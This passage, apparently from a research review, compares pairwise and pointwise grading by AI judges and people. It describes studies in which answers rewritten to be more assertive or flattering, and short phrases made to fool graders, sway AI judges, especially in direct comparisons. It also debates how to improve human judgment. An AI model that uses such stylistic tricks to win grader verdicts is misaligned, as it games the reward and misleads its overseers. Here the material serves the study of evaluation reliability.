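Comparisons usually did better than scores when people judged, but they may make AI graders easier to distract. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and had a language model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four open models then judged the pairs again. The rewritten loser won in about 35 percent of cases when the models compared the two answers directly, but in only 9 percent when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. Some of the rewrites may have improved the answer, but that would not explain the gap between the two formats.

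In another test, Tripathi and colleagues used answers that followed all of their formatting instructions and differed only in style. The models gave such answers identical scores 85 to 93 percent of the time, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of direct comparisons, although the prompt allowed ties. Scoring was clearly better here because there was no real difference to detect. But the coarseness of scores is a drawback when there is a small real difference, as with the simulated landings that a model scored the same but ranked differently.

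*SoK* describes a legal grading study with the opposite result, in which attorneys judged answers written at several levels of quality. The attorneys recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly when they compared answers, but barely did when they scored them with a rubric. An AI grader also matched the attorneys' rankings more closely when it compared answers than when it scored them. The review cites other work in which short phrases designed to fool any grader had less effect on comparisons than on scores.

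These findings are compatible if a side-by-side view makes every difference more noticeable, whether or not it matters. Comparing helped with the legal answers because they differed in quality, and it hurt when Tripathi and colleagues deliberately added differences in style. During training, an agent's answers to the same prompt tend to become more alike in quality, so the remaining differences may be mostly in style.

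It is unclear how much an answer's length still sways AI graders. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for any of their 21 models, most of which were newer than the ones Tripathi and colleagues used. But good answers are often longer, so even an unbiased grader should show some correlation. The study also used ordinary answers, which are a weaker test of length bias than deliberately padded ones.

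A compromise is to compare two answers on one criterion at a time. *Open Rubric System* (2026) does this because a rubric score for a single answer depends on the grader's idea of what makes an answer good in general, which may shift between prompts. Narrow criteria also reduce the influence of style on the verdict. *SoK* reports that on American law exams, AI graders that used a rubric to compare answers did as well as those that used one to score them, so combining comparison with a rubric may at least not make grading worse.

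### More accurate people, or learning that tolerates inconsistency?

Most of these remedies assume that human judgments are flawed measurements of something, and try to improve the measurements. Supporters of this approach also suggest using experts from different cultures, letting people deliberate, paying them to think carefully, and giving them AI assistants that point out biases and consequences they have missed.

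Critics think it is a mistake to rely on this. People are inconsistent even under neutral conditions, and their conclusions depend on what they happen to read and how someone framed the argument. If two equally careful reading lists lead the same person to opposite views, it isn't clear which view is accurate. Snap judgments may also be part of what people value, not just errors to train away. These critics would rather an AI learned a description of human values that holds up despite inconsistency and disagreement.

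Supporters of better judgment reply that someone has to check whether the AI has learned such a description, and that only people can. The critics answer that a capable AI could predict a committee's verdict, so the committee wouldn't always need to meet. But a perfect prediction would include the committee's mistakes, which is Yudkowsky's point about ratings. People's values also change, and a system that performed well in testing may behave differently later, so there is a strong case for continuing to ask real people.

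Each side is more convincing about a different kind of judgment. A question about a medical dose has a right answer, and an overseer who gets it wrong would want to know, so more expertise and better tools are worthwhile. Careful people may never all agree on the right tone for a condolence letter, and pressing raters to agree could do harm. In the mock jury experiments, deliberation made awards more erratic. If an AI learned the range of acceptable tones, little would be lost if it couldn't identify the best one.

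The hard cases mix facts and values, such as how to describe a risky treatment to a frightened patient. Raters who reconsider contradictory answers may catch factual mistakes, but as in the betting experiments, giving in to pressure doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. That pressure could also come from an AI assistant.
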